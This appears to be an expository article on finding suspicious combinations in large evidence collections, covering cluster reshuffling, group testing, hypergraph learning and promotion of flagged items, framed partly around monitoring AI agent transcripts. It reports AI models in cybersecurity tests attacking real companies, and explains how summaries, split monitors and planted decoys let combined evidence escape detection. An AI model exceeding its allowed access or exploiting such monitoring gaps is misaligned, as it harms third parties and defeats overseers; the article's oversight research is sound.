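# Carrying suspicious items forward when searching a large body of evidence in clusters

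## Searching evidence in clusters, and what random reshuffling costs

Searching in clusters is a way to examine a body of evidence too large for one reader. The searcher divides the evidence into groups, gives each group to a reader, then shuffles all the evidence and repeats the process. Some facts can be found only by reading two or three pieces of evidence together, and reshuffling can put pieces from different groups into the same one. This approach suits any large collection of records, such as scientific papers, accounts or case files. It is also relevant to overseeing AI systems, which produce records faster than people can read them. However, the method needs many shuffles. One proposed remedy is to carry forward the items that looked suspicious and give them more chances to be grouped together.

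### Two graphs with the same noise

In 2001, researchers at Bell Labs published two papers on transistors made from a single layer of organic molecules, one in *Nature* and the other in *Science*. The papers dealt with slightly different materials. Each had a graph of the device's behaviour, with some noise at the ends of the curve, and neither graph looked odd on its own. When colleagues laid one curve over the other, the noise matched down to each supposedly random wiggle, as Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) recounts. Separate experiments do not produce the same noise, so at least one of the graphs had to be wrong.

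The lead author, Jan Hendrik Schön, said that he had mixed up his figures, and published a correction. Paul McEuen of Cornell University then found the same high-voltage tail in a third paper, about yet another material, and he and Lydia Sohn of Princeton found two more sets of matching curves. Six papers were now under suspicion. Physicists were already uneasy because no other team could reproduce the work, but matching noise has very few innocent explanations, far fewer than a failure to reproduce a difficult experiment.

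The investigating committee (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*) could not settle the matter by checking each result on its own, because Schön had deleted virtually all his raw data and no working device survived. The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Much of the evidence was the same data presented as results for different materials, devices or conditions. Some of this reuse was visible in a single figure, such as one on superconductivity that contained the same curve several times, but the discovery that began the affair required a reader who had seen two papers.

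### Why overseers divide the evidence, and what summaries lose

People who oversee AI systems have the same problem on a larger scale. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, leaves a transcript of everything it wrote and did. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a British government exercise in which agents built on nine models worked on 71 cybersecurity tasks and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, accept that nobody can read every transcript in a large dataset. They recommend reading a sample and running automated scanners, from simple word searches to language models, over the rest.

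Sampling works much worse for combinations than for single items. A random tenth of the evidence has a one in ten chance of containing a given item, but only a one in a hundred chance of containing both members of a given pair, and a one in a thousand chance of containing all three members of a given triple.

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The review missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them to the company's model Claude for a second look. The search found the same four incidents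 and no others as serious.

One of these incidents is close to a pair of the Bell Labs kind. The testers had given a model a fictional company to attack, and the model attacked a real company of the same name. A transcript in which a model attacks its assigned target is what a cybersecurity test should produce. Connecting the test environment to the internet by mistake is a configuration fault that harms nobody by itself, but the two together amount to a break-in. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), a public broadcaster's report, dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April, and neither Anthropic nor the companies concerned knew of any of them until the July review. Once reviewers knew to look for internet access, they could pick out the transcripts one at a time. Before that, a reader with only the transcript had much less evidence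 of a problem.

Human readers are limited by time, and language models by how much text they can take in at once. A model's accuracy also tends to fall well before it reaches that limit. Overseers therefore split the material, and the obvious way to recombine it is to summarise each part and read the summaries together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system of this sort at Anthropic. One model compresses each exchange with a user, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), into a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on the overall pattern, usually for a single user. The system is meant to catch conduct that is harmless in each instance but harmful in bulk. For example, someone who asks the model to click a button on a website may be testing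 the site or running a click farm to defraud advertisers, and an overseer can't tell which from a single click.

This works if each summary keeps the detail that will matter later. For a click farm it probably does, since the click is the main thing that happened. In other cases the summariser has to know in advance what to keep. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list by giving each reader one stretch of it. Each reader has to report the two smallest numbers in its stretch. If each reported only the second-smallest, the answer would be missing whenever the two smallest numbers in the whole list were in different stretches. Where nobody can write such an instruction, Xu and colleagues expect the divided search to fall short however good the model is.

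The Bell Labs papers show how easily this happens. A good summary of either one would have given the material, the transistor's design and how well it performed, but not the shape of the noise. A reader of both summaries would have seen only two successful experiments.

Checks on summary quality can miss this sort of loss. Human raters at Anthropic judged 98% of the summaries sufficiently complete, but they compared each summary with the exchange it summarized. They would not have counted a detail as missing if it mattered only alongside another exchange.

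The same thing can go wrong with arguments. In recursive debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, two AI debaters break a large claim into smaller ones until one is small enough for a human judge to assess. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a debater might define a term differently in different subclaims. A judge who sees the subclaims separately can accept each one, even though the argument that rests on them is invalid. Some forms of debate punish such inconsistency by letting debaters cross-examine each other, but the form the team based its proposal on does not.

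Summaries may drop the decisive detail, so it is safer to let readers see the original items and to keep changing which items they see together.

### The reading model

A simple model is enough to calculate how much work such a search takes. An *item* is one piece of evidence, such as a document, a log entry or a claim, and there are n of them. A *cluster* is a group of items that one reader goes through together, and its *capacity*, b, is the largest number of items it can hold. A *reading* is one reader going through one cluster, and the work of a search is measured in readings. A *round* is one complete pass over the items being searched. If every cluster is full, a round over the whole body of evidence takes m = n/b readings. Readers can work side by side within a round, so the number of rounds determines how long a search lasts.

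The items include a *decisive set* of k items that settle the question when somebody reads them together. For the first two Bell Labs graphs, k is 2. A cluster *fires* when its reader recognises a complete decisive set in it. A reader may also *flag* an item as suspicious, whether or not the cluster fires. A physicist who put a question mark beside one of Schön's curves because it looked a little too clean would have flagged it, but the cluster could have fired only if it also contained the other curve.

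*Random reshuffling* is the simplest way to search. In every round the searcher divides all n items into clusters at random and ignores the results of earlier rounds. The calculations below assume that a reader who sees a complete decisive set always recognises it. If readers recognise it only half the time, every average doubles.

### How long random reshuffling takes

Suppose the searcher deals the items into clusters as a dealer deals cards, and follow the members of the decisive set. The first member lands somewhere, and it does not matter where. Its cluster has b − 1 places left, out of n − 1 places left altogether, so the second member joins it with chance (b − 1)/(n − 1). If it does, b − 2 places remain out of n − 2, and the third member joins them with chance (b − 2)/(n − 2). The chance that all k members share a cluster in a given round is the product of these fractions:

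P = (b − 1)/(n − 1) × (b − 2)/(n − 2) × … × (b − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)

P is the product of (b − i)/(n − i) for i from 1 to k − 1. When clusters are much larger than the decisive set, each fraction is close to b/n, which is 1/m, so P is roughly 1/m^(k−1). The true figure is always slightly lower, because each member already in the cluster takes up a place. Since every round is a fresh draw, the search takes 1/P rounds on average, or m/P readings.

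Suppose there are 10,000 items in clusters of 100, so that each round takes 100 readings. If a single item settled the question by itself, one round would be sure to find it. For a pair, the chance that both items land in the same cluster in a given round is 99/9,999, or 1 in 101. The search therefore takes 101 rounds on average, or 10,100 readings.

The pair takes 101 rounds to meet on average, but the number varies widely between searches. The chance that it has still not met after r rounds is (100/101)^r. Half of all searches succeed within 70 rounds, but 37% are still going after 101. A searcher who wants a 95% chance of success needs about 301 rounds, or 30,100 readings. Earlier failures don't change the odds, so a searcher who has gone 300 rounds without success should still expect to need another 101 on average.

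A third member makes the search about a hundred times longer. The chance that all three land in the same cluster is 99/9,999 × 98/9,998, or about 1 in 10,300, so finding them takes about 10,300 rounds on average, or over a million readings. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 3.1 million readings. With four members, the average exceeds 100 million readings, which makes random reshuffling impractical.

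Larger clusters help a great deal. The number of readings is roughly m^k, so doubling the capacity divides the work by about four for a pair and by about eight for a triple. For 10,000 items the averages are:

| Capacity (b) | Readings per round (m) | Rounds for a pair | Readings for a pair | Rounds for a triple | Readings for a triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 204 | 40,800 | 42,500 | 8.5 million |
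| 100 | 100 | 101 | 10,100 | 10,300 | 1.03 million |
| 200 | 50 | 50 | 2,510 | 2,540 | 127,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The table overstates the advantage of large clusters for two reasons. Reading 200 items is twice the work of reading 100, so doubling the cluster size only halves the work of finding a pair when work is measured by items read. Readers also overlook more in larger clusters. By the same measure, clusters of 200 become less efficient than clusters of 100 once a reader of 200 items recognises the pair less than half as often as a reader of 100 would.

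A search tends to end sooner when the evidence contains more than one decisive pair. Schön's third paper shared its high-voltage noise with the first two, and any two of the three would have revealed the duplication. Three such items hidden among 10,000 form three decisive pairs, and it takes about 34 rounds on average for one of those pairs to meet. A larger body of evidence lengthens the search. With capacity held fixed, doubling the number of items quadruples the readings needed for a given pair to meet. If an overseer shuffled the 9.2 million transcripts from Anthropic's second-stage scan into clusters of 100, which is generous given how long transcripts can be, a given pair would take about 93,000 rounds to meet, or some 8.5 billion cluster readings.

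Part of this work is repetition. By round 301 of the running example, the average pair has shared a cluster three times, yet one pair in twenty has never done so. A list of clusters planned in advance to avoid such repeats, called a covering design, saves only some of the waste. The 10,000 items form 49,995,000 pairs and one cluster holds 4,950 of them, so any such list needs at least 10,100 readings to bring every pair together. Random reshuffling needs the same number on average to bring one particular pair together.

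To do much better than random reshuffling, a searcher has to learn something from the clusters that did not reveal the pair. After the first round of 100 readings, readers have seen every item, including both members of the pair, and may have flagged one or the other even though the two were in different clusters. Those flags might shorten the search for a cluster that contains both.

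## Group testing: how adaptive rounds find single items and whole sets

Group testing is the study of how to find a few unusual ("defective") items among many by testing them in batches, or pools. The methods that need the fewest tests choose each pool based on earlier results, and they can find two defective items among 10,000 with no more than 30 tests. Random reshuffling needs 10,100 readings on average to bring a pair together in a collection of that size. Much of the difference comes from group testing's assumptions that a defective item can be detected without a partner and that a pool can be any size. Neither assumption holds for readers of limited capacity who are looking for a combination of items.

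### Pooling blood samples

In the 1940s the United States army had to screen large numbers of conscripts for syphilis. It had an accurate blood test, but the disease was rare and nearly every test came back negative. In 1943 Robert Dorfman pointed out that a laboratory could mix blood from several men and test the mixture. If the mixture is negative, none of the men has syphilis. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately.

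Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026) explain in their survey *Group Testing* that the saving depends on the size of the pools. Suppose that n items include k defective ones and that each pool holds s items. (Here k counts defective items that can each be detected alone. It will again mean the size of a decisive set when we turn to items that can be detected only together.) The first round takes n/s tests. At most k pools can be positive, so the second round takes at most ks tests. Larger pools mean fewer tests in the first round but more in the second. The total is smallest when the two rounds take the same number of tests, which happens at s = √(n/k) and gives at most 2√(nk) tests.

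For two defective items among 10,000, the best pool size is about 71 items. The first round takes 141 tests and the second at most 142, for a total of at most 283. Testing every item separately would take 10,000.

### Halving, and the limit on any method

*Binary splitting* keeps pooling after a positive result, whereas Dorfman's laboratory stops. The searcher tests half of the positive pool. If that half is positive, it becomes the new pool. If it is negative, the other half must contain a defective item, so the searcher splits that half next without testing it first. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 14 tests are enough to get from 10,000 items down to one, because 2^14 is 16,384.

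The searcher then sets the defective item aside and tests everything else in one pool. If the result is positive, the halving starts again. Finding all k defective items among n this way takes about k log₂ n tests, plus a small multiple of k for the extra checks. Here log₂ n is the number of halvings that reduce n to 1, about 13.3 for 10,000.

Some of these tests are nearly useless when there are many defective items, since half of a large pool will almost certainly contain one. A refinement based on work by Frank Hwang divides the items into k groups of n/k and applies binary splitting to each group. Each group contains one defective item on average, so the results are much less predictable. The number of tests falls to k log₂(n/k) + O(k), where O(k) is an extra amount that grows no faster than k. With 100 defective items among 10,000, the refinement reduces the worst case from 1,501 tests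 to 900. With only two defective items, it makes little difference. The main term is then about 25 tests, and the extra checks bring the guaranteed maximum to 30.

No method can do much better, because each test has two possible results, so T tests have only 2^T possible patterns of results. To be certain of the answer, a searcher needs a different pattern for every possible set of defective items. Twenty-five tests have only 33.6 million patterns, too few for the 49,995,000 pairs among 10,000 items, so the searcher needs at least 26 tests. This *counting bound* also limits a searcher who accepts some chance of error. With 20 tests, the chance of identifying a randomly placed pair of defective items is at most about 2%.

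### Tests and rounds

Binary splitting uses few tests but many rounds, because the searcher needs each result before choosing the next pool, so thirty tests can take thirty rounds. Dorfman's scheme needs over nine times as many tests but finishes in two rounds. That may be better for an overseer with a hundred readers who would otherwise have to wait for one another.

A search can use both few tests and few rounds. *Randomized Group Testing Both Query-Optimal And Minimal Adaptive*, by Damaschke and Muhammad, uses an already well-known method to show that a single round will find the defective item if there is only one. The searcher numbers the items in binary, so each of 10,000 items has a label of 14 zeros and ones. One pool contains every item whose label has a 1 in the first place, another every item with a 1 in the second place, and so on. A pool is positive exactly when the defective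 item's label has a 1 in that place, so the 14 results together give the label.

When two items are defective, the test results can match the label of a different item. Items labelled 0101 and 0011, for example, produce the results 0111. Damaschke and Muhammad therefore use one round to separate the defective items and a second to identify them. In a simple version for two defective items, the searcher deals the 10,000 items into 20 cells of 500 and tests each cell. One time in 20, both defective items are in the same cell and the method fails. Otherwise two cells test positive, and nine label pools in each are enough to identify the items, for a total of 38 tests.

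| Method, for two defective items among 10,000 | Tests | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every item | 10,000 | 1 |
| Dorfman's scheme, pools of 71 | at most 283 | 2 |
| Cells and labels (fails one time in 20) | 38 | 2 |
| Binary splitting | at most 30 | up to 30 |
| Counting bound, for certainty | at least 26 | any |

Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Group Testing*, proved that two rounds are enough to match the best fully adaptive methods if the collection is very large and the searcher accepts a small chance of error. A *non-adaptive* design uses only one round. The searcher fixes every pool in advance, puts each item into several pools, and works out afterwards which items would explain the results. Such designs can also match adaptive ones if fewer than about n^0.41 of the n items are defective. For 10,000 items that is a little over 40, although the theorem describes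 what happens as n grows without limit.

Finding the defective items with certainty takes many more tests in a single round. For the searcher to read off k defective items without risk of error, a fixed list of pools needs at least (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 tests, or one per item if that is fewer. For 100 defective items among 10,000, the minimum is 5,151 tests, whereas binary splitting needs at most 900.

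All these methods assume that one defective item makes its pool positive, whatever else is in the pool. A negative result therefore clears every item in the pool, and if a pool is positive but one half tests negative, the other half must contain a defective item. The assumption is false for the Bell Labs papers, because a reader who found nothing wrong in a cluster with only one of Schön's two graphs would not have cleared that graph.

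### Pools that need a complete set

Chemists face the same difficulty when they look for reactions. Some chemicals react only in combination, so a mixture reacts only if it contains every member of at least one reacting group. Angluin and Chen (2006) use this example in *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* to introduce a version of group testing in which a pool is positive only if it contains a complete set. Austhof, Reyzin and Tani (2025) trace the problem to a 1999 paper by David Torney in *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries*. It now has several names, including group testing for complexes. A *hypergraph* is a collection of items together with certain sets of those items, called hyperedges. In the terms of the reading model, the hyperedges are the decisive sets, and a positive test is a cluster that fires.

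The searcher can't apply binary splitting directly to the possible pairs because, as Austhof and colleagues point out, the searcher chooses items, and that choice determines which pairs are in the pool. A pool of 5,000 items out of 10,000 contains only a quarter of all the pairs. To have an even chance of containing a given pair, a pool must hold about 7,070 items.

Ordinary binary splitting also fails. If the searcher divides 10,000 items in half, the members of a pair end up in different halves about half the time. Both halves then test negative even though the whole collection tests positive, so the searcher has no reason to prefer one half to the other.

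Angluin and Chen solve this by removing part of a positive pool and testing what remains. Their procedure FIND-ONE-VERTEX finds one member of a complete set. It tracks a pool known to be positive and a group of suspects within it. The suspects are chosen so that the pool would be negative without them, so every complete set in the pool includes at least one suspect. At the start, all the items are suspects.

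At each step the searcher removes half the suspects from the pool and tests the rest. There are two possible results:

- If the rest is negative, the removed half contains an item that the pool needs. The searcher puts that half back, and its members become the new suspects.
- If the rest is still positive, the searcher discards the removed half. The pool would be negative without the remaining suspects as well, so they become the new suspects.

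Either way, the number of suspects halves. When only one is left, it must belong to every complete set in the pool. A second procedure, FIND-ONE-EDGE, repeats the search to find the other members, and every later test includes the items already found.

### Finding a pair among eight items

Suppose there are eight items and the decisive set is the pair 3 and 6. The searcher knows only that all eight together test positive.

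| Test | Suspects | Removed | Pool tested | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | negative | Suspects are 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | positive | Discard 1 and 2; suspects are 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | negative | Item 3 is a member |
| 4 | none | all but 3 | 3 | negative | Item 3 needs a partner |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 7, 8 | negative | Suspects are 4, 5, 6 |
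| 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5 | 3, 6, 7, 8 | positive | Discard 4 and 5; item 6 is a member |
| 7 | none | all but 3, 6 | 3, 6 | positive | The pair is complete |

Test 1 shows how this method differs from binary splitting. The pool of items 5 to 8 tests negative even though it contains item 6, and the searcher does not clear any of the four items. They all stay in the pool for test 2, where item 3 can be tested together with item 6. From test 4 onwards, the searcher can safely keep item 3 in every pool because test 3 has shown that the remaining items are negative without it.

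Tests 4 and 7 only check whether the set is complete. A searcher who already knew the decisive set was a pair could skip them and finish in five tests. Eight items form 28 pairs, so by the counting bound no method can guarantee success in fewer than five.

The number of tests grows slowly with the size of the collection. Finding each member takes one search of about log₂ n tests, so finding a set of k members takes about k log₂ n tests, plus one check per member. Among 10,000 items, the procedure isolates a pair in at most 30 tests and a triple in at most 45. The counting bound for a triple is 38 tests, so no procedure can guarantee finding one in many fewer than 45.

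The searcher does not need to know the set's size in advance. If several complete sets exist, the procedure finds one of them, but the searcher cannot choose which.

Angluin and Chen also reduce the number of rounds by giving the items binary labels before the search begins. With labels, a searcher can find a single pair in two rounds. In the first round, the searcher tests two pools for each place in the label, one with all the items that have a 0 there and one with all the items that have a 1. The two members of the pair have the same digit in that place if one of the pools is positive, and different digits if both are negative. With 14-digit labels, the searcher needs 28 tests to learn every digit the two labels share and every place where they differ.

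The searcher still has to work out which digits go together in the places where the two labels differ. The searcher picks one of those places as a reference. For each of the others, the second round tests a pool of all the items whose digit there equals their digit in the reference place. Either both members of the pair are in this pool or neither is, so the result shows which digit in that place goes with which reference digit. The second round takes at most 13 tests, so the whole search takes at most 41.

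### What a capacity limit changes

The early pools in these searches are too large for a reader who can take in 100 items at a time. The first test of FIND-ONE-VERTEX on 10,000 items uses a pool of 5,000, and each label pool contains roughly half the collection.

A capacity limit does little harm when searching for single defective items. Aldridge and colleagues describe a version of binary splitting in which no pool may hold more than b items. To find k defective items among n, the searcher first tests n/b pools that together cover every item, then splits the positive ones, using n/b + k log₂ b + O(k) tests in total. For two defective items among 10,000 and pools of 100, that is at most 116 tests, 100 of which are the first round that covers every item once.

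The limit on cluster size matters much more for a decisive pair. FIND-ONE-EDGE has to begin with a positive pool, and without a limit the searcher can use the whole collection. With clusters of 100, the searcher first has to try one grouping after another, as in random reshuffling, until both members of the pair fall in the same cluster.

Once a cluster tests positive, every later pool is part of that cluster, so it fits within the reader's capacity. Isolating a set of k items in a cluster of b takes about k log₂ b readings. With clusters of 100, this comes to at most 16 readings for a pair and 24 for a triple, including the checks. These readings are needed only when the reader can tell that something in the cluster is wrong but cannot point to the items responsible, such as the matching graphs.

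Adaptive testing therefore saves a lot of work, but only in the part of the search that already took little. It can reduce the work inside a fired cluster from thousands of possible pairs to 16 readings, but it does not reduce the average of 10,100 readings before any cluster fires.

The counting bound allows a far shorter search, but it is only a minimum, and a method comes close to it only if its test results are hard to predict. A yes-or-no test yields the most information, one *bit*, when both results are equally likely. A random cluster of 100 very rarely contains the pair, so the searcher can nearly always predict the result, and a reading yields only about 0.0015 bits. A cluster that does not fire rules out only the pairs inside it and clears no individual item. A later section uses this to derive a limit on every strategy that learns only from whether clusters fire.

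### When there are several sets

So far the collection has contained one decisive set. A real body of evidence may contain many combinations that look suspicious to a reader, some important and some innocent. M is the number of such sets, and r is the number of items in the largest. The lowercase m still stands for the readings in a round. The next few results again allow pools of any size.

If there are only a few sets, finding them all takes only slightly more tests than finding them one by one. D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, give an adaptive method that finds M sets of r items each in about M × r × log₂ n tests when M and r stay fixed and n, the number of items, is very large. This matches the counting bound. For five triples among 10,000 items, the formula gives about 200 tests, but the method also needs extra tests, whose number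 depends on M and r and can be large for a collection of that size.

Larger numbers of sets are still manageable if all the sets are the same size. For this case, Angluin and Chen have a method in which the number of tests grows in proportion to M, but also steeply with r. After finding one set, the searcher needs pools that could reveal another without containing the first. To find such pools, the method draws random ones, many of them built around items it has already found, an idea used again below for partial leads.

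Fixing all the pools in advance is harder here than in ordinary group testing. Austhof and colleagues cite a proof that, even for pairs, a non-adaptive search may need a number of tests that grows with the square of M. The difficulty comes from awkward arrangements of the sets. They also show that a number of tests proportional to M log n is enough if the sets are all the same size and scattered at random.

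Working out the answer from so many results can be slow, because the simplest method checks every possible triple, and 10,000 items form about 167 billion of them. Pham and Ta (2026), in *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs*, avoid checking them all when the triples being sought are sparse enough. Their method divides the items into blocks, uses the negative pools to rule out whole combinations of blocks, and then examines smaller blocks within the remaining combinations.

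### How small sets hide a large one

Sets of different sizes cause a more serious problem. A pool that contains a complete pair is positive whatever else it contains, so its result gives no information about a larger set in the same pool. To detect the larger set, the searcher needs a pool that contains every member of that set and no complete pair. Angluin and Chen (2004), in *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge*, proved that such pools can be so hard to find that a search for M sets of up to r items needs Ω((2M/r)^(r/2)) tests in the worst case. Ω means that the number grows at least as fast as the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor.

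A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 30 items are split into three groups of ten, and any two items from the same group form a complete pair. Each group contains 45 pairs, for a total of 135. If we then add a single triple with one member from each group, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible triples.

Any pool with two items from the same group is positive because of the pair. A pool can therefore give information about the triple only if it contains at most one item from each group, and such a pool tests at most one of the 1,000 possible triples. The searcher may have to try 999 of them to be sure of the answer. Without the pairs, FIND-ONE-EDGE would isolate the triple in at most 18 tests.

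These numbers agree with a version of the bound in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2014). With r groups of g items, there are r × g(g − 1)/2 pairs and one large set, and the bound is g^r − 1 tests. When g is large, M is close to rg²/2, so g is close to √(2M/r). Substituting this into g^r gives the expression in Angluin and Chen's formula.

The bound also grows faster with the number of sets when the largest set has more members. For r = 2 the formula gives M, so pairs do not hide other pairs in this way. Doubling the number of sets multiplies the bound by about 2.8 when the largest set is a triple, by 4 when it has four members, and by 32 when it has ten.

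### What this means for decoys

In a search of real evidence, the small sets could be decoys, innocent combinations that make a cluster fire. For example, two invoices with the same number may suggest fraud when one is only a reprint. Someone who wanted to hide a larger scheme could plant such pairs. Even if the searcher in the 30-item example knew all 135 decoy pairs from the start, they could still face 1,000 possible triples, because it is hard to make a pool that contains no decoy.

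The arrangement of the decoys matters as much as their number. In the example, each item belongs to nine decoy pairs. Suppose instead that the 30 items form 15 decoy pairs with no item in common, and that the triple's members are in three different pairs. If the searcher picks one item at random from each pair, the resulting pool of 15 contains no decoy pair and has a one in eight chance of including the whole triple. Finding a positive pool takes about eight tests on average, and isolating the triple takes at most 15 more. In *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs*, Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang (2022) prove more generally that when no item belongs to more than one set, the number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of items, even if the sets differ in size.

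The bound also assumes that each test gives only a yes or no. A reader can instead write down every suspicious combination in a cluster, and a perfect reader who did so would find the triple among the 30 items in one reading. This advantage is lost if the reader stops at the first thing that looks wrong, or if the searcher records only that the cluster looked suspicious.

Small random clusters also offer some protection against decoys. If the 30 items are scattered among 10,000, only about one cluster in 75 will contain any of the 135 decoy pairs. Gathering suspicious items into a smaller pool brings the members of a decisive set together sooner, but it does the same for the decoys. If a pool of 300 items includes all 30 and the searcher shuffles it into three clusters of 100, the average cluster will contain about 15 decoy pairs.

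## Promoting flagged items into later rounds

Promotion means gathering the items that readers flagged into a smaller pool, then shuffling and reading that pool again. The members of a decisive set end up in the same cluster much sooner among 500 items than among 10,000, so a search that would have taken thousands of readings can finish in little more than a hundred. This saving depends on readers flagging each member of the set while the other members are in different clusters.

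Two rates determine how well promotion works. The *hit rate*, q, is the chance that a reader flags a member of the decisive set when its partners are absent. The *false-flag rate*, α, is the chance that a reader flags an item outside the set. The difference q − α is the *marginal signal*, which is how much reading an item without its partners reveals about whether it belongs to the set.

### The algorithm

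Dorfman's laboratory carried forward every man from a positive pool. Here readers pick out individual items from clusters that have not fired.

1. Divide all n items at random into m clusters and read each cluster once.
2. If a cluster fires, stop. Otherwise put every flagged item into a pool and set the rest aside.
3. If the pool fits into one cluster, give it to one reader.
4. If it does not fit, shuffle it into clusters at random and read them all.
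5. Repeat step 4 until a cluster fires or the budget runs out.

The pool stays the same after step 2. In later rounds the readers only look for the complete set and discard nothing more.

### Cost and chance of success

Nearly all the items lie outside the decisive set, so readers flag about αn of them in the first round. These fill αn/b clusters, which is αm. Random reshuffling of the whole collection takes about m^k readings, and the pool has αm clusters instead of m, so searching it takes about (αm)^k readings on average. With the first round added, the total is

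readings ≈ m + (αm)^k

This holds when the pool is larger than one cluster. If the pool fits in one cluster, the total is m + 1. The chance that all k members reach the pool is q^k, as long as a reader's misses are independent of each other.

Promotion reduces the work of finding the combination by a factor of 1/α^k compared with random reshuffling. With a false-flag rate α of 5%, that factor is 400 for a pair and 8,000 for a triple.

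The running example has 10,000 items in clusters of 100 and readers with a hit rate of 0.9. If their false-flag rate is only 0.5%, they flag about 50 ordinary items. These fit into a single cluster along with any flagged members of the set, so the search takes 101 readings. It has a 0.81 (0.9²) chance of finding a pair and a 0.73 (0.9³) chance of finding a triple.

With a false-flag rate of 5%, the pool has about 500 items and fills five clusters. A pair shares a cluster in about one round in five, so finding it takes about 25 more readings, for a total of 125. A triple shares a cluster in about one round in 26, which brings the total to about 230. The chances of success are still 0.81 for the pair and 0.73 for the triple, because they depend only on the hit rate.

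Random reshuffling always succeeds eventually, after an average of 10,100 readings for a pair and 1.03 million for a triple. The last column of the table therefore gives the number of readings it needs to match promotion's chance of success.

| Decisive set | Chance of success | Promotion, α = 0.5% | Promotion, α = 5% | Random reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 81% | 101 | 125 | 16,700 |
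| Triple | 73% | 101 | 230 | 1.3 million |

The figures for promotion are averages over searches in which the whole set reached the pool. If a reader missed a member in the first round, reshuffling the pool will never find the set, and the searcher gets no warning, so it is important to decide in advance when to stop. In a pool of 500, 14 rounds bring a pair together about 95% of the time if both members are there. A searcher who stops then has used 170 readings and had a 77% chance of success. If the search failed and the pair does exist, there is about an 84% chance that a reader missed a member in the first round. Starting again with all 10,000 items therefore makes more sense than reshuffling the same 500. Two complete attempts succeed about 95% of the time, provided that a reader who missed an item once is no more likely than anyone else to miss it again.

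The pool could be cut again by reading the 500 items once and keeping only those that readers flag a second time. This would leave about 25 ordinary items, and the whole search would take 106 readings. But each member of a pair or triple would then have to survive two cuts, so the chance of keeping a pair would fall from 0.81 to 0.66, and of keeping a triple from 0.73 to 0.53. For a pair, that is a large loss for a saving of 19 readings.

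### Quotas instead of flags

Search systems that rank documents with language models promote items similarly. In TourRank, described in *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), a model might split 100 documents into ten groups of ten, choose the five most relevant from each, and divide the 50 winners into new groups. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) reports a tournament that cut 151 scientific papers to 40 and then to ten finalists. The tournament took about 20 model calls and cost seven cents per query. The filter in *ListK* (2026) shuffles a collection into bins and keeps a fixed number of items from each.

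These systems use a quota instead of the flags in the algorithm above. If 100 readers each read 100 items and promote exactly five, the pool has 500 items, and the searcher knows in advance how much work each later round will take. But a reader who finds six suspicious items has to drop one, and a reader who finds none has to promote five ordinary items.

How the searcher divides the items into groups also matters more under a quota. *Deal With It* (2026) considers 100 documents that a search engine has ranked, split into five groups of 20, with four advancing from each. If one group receives the top 20, only four of them can advance. If the searcher deals the documents out in rank order, one to each group in turn, each group receives four of the top 20 and all 20 can advance.

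That arrangement is good for judging items one by one, but it is slightly worse than a random shuffle for finding a combination. If the members of a decisive set are among the most suspicious items, spreading those items evenly across the clusters tends to separate the members. A searcher could spread items evenly in the first round, to judge each one fairly, and then put the most suspicious items together in the pool.

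### Choosing the threshold

A reader can give each item a suspicion score, and the searcher then sets the threshold for flagging it. The two cases above had the same hit rate but different false-flag rates, so their readers differed in skill. For a given reader, a stricter threshold lowers both rates.

To see the trade-off, suppose that ordinary items' scores follow a bell curve and members' scores follow the same curve moved up by 2.93 standard deviations. This reader has a hit rate of 90% when the false-flag rate is 5%. The results below show the effect of moving the threshold, again with 10,000 items and clusters of 100. The readings are averages for searches in which the whole set reached the pool.

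| False-flag rate | Hit rate | Chance of keeping a pair | Readings for a pair | Chance of keeping a triple | Readings for a triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64% | 41% | 101 | 26% | 101 |
| 5% | 90% | 81% | 125 | 73% | 230 |
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 200 | 86% | 1,130 |
| 20% | 98% | 96% | 500 | 95% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 2,600 | 99.5% | 129,000 |

The strictest threshold loses more than half of all pairs and saves only 24 readings compared with the next row. The first round takes 100 readings whatever the threshold, so once the pool takes few readings to search, shrinking it further saves little. A loose threshold enlarges the pool, but the number of readings is still manageable for a pair. Promoting a fifth of all items keeps 96% of pairs and takes only a twentieth of the readings that random reshuffling does. A loose threshold adds more readings when the set is larger. For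 a triple, promoting a fifth of the items takes 8,300 readings, and promoting half takes 129,000.

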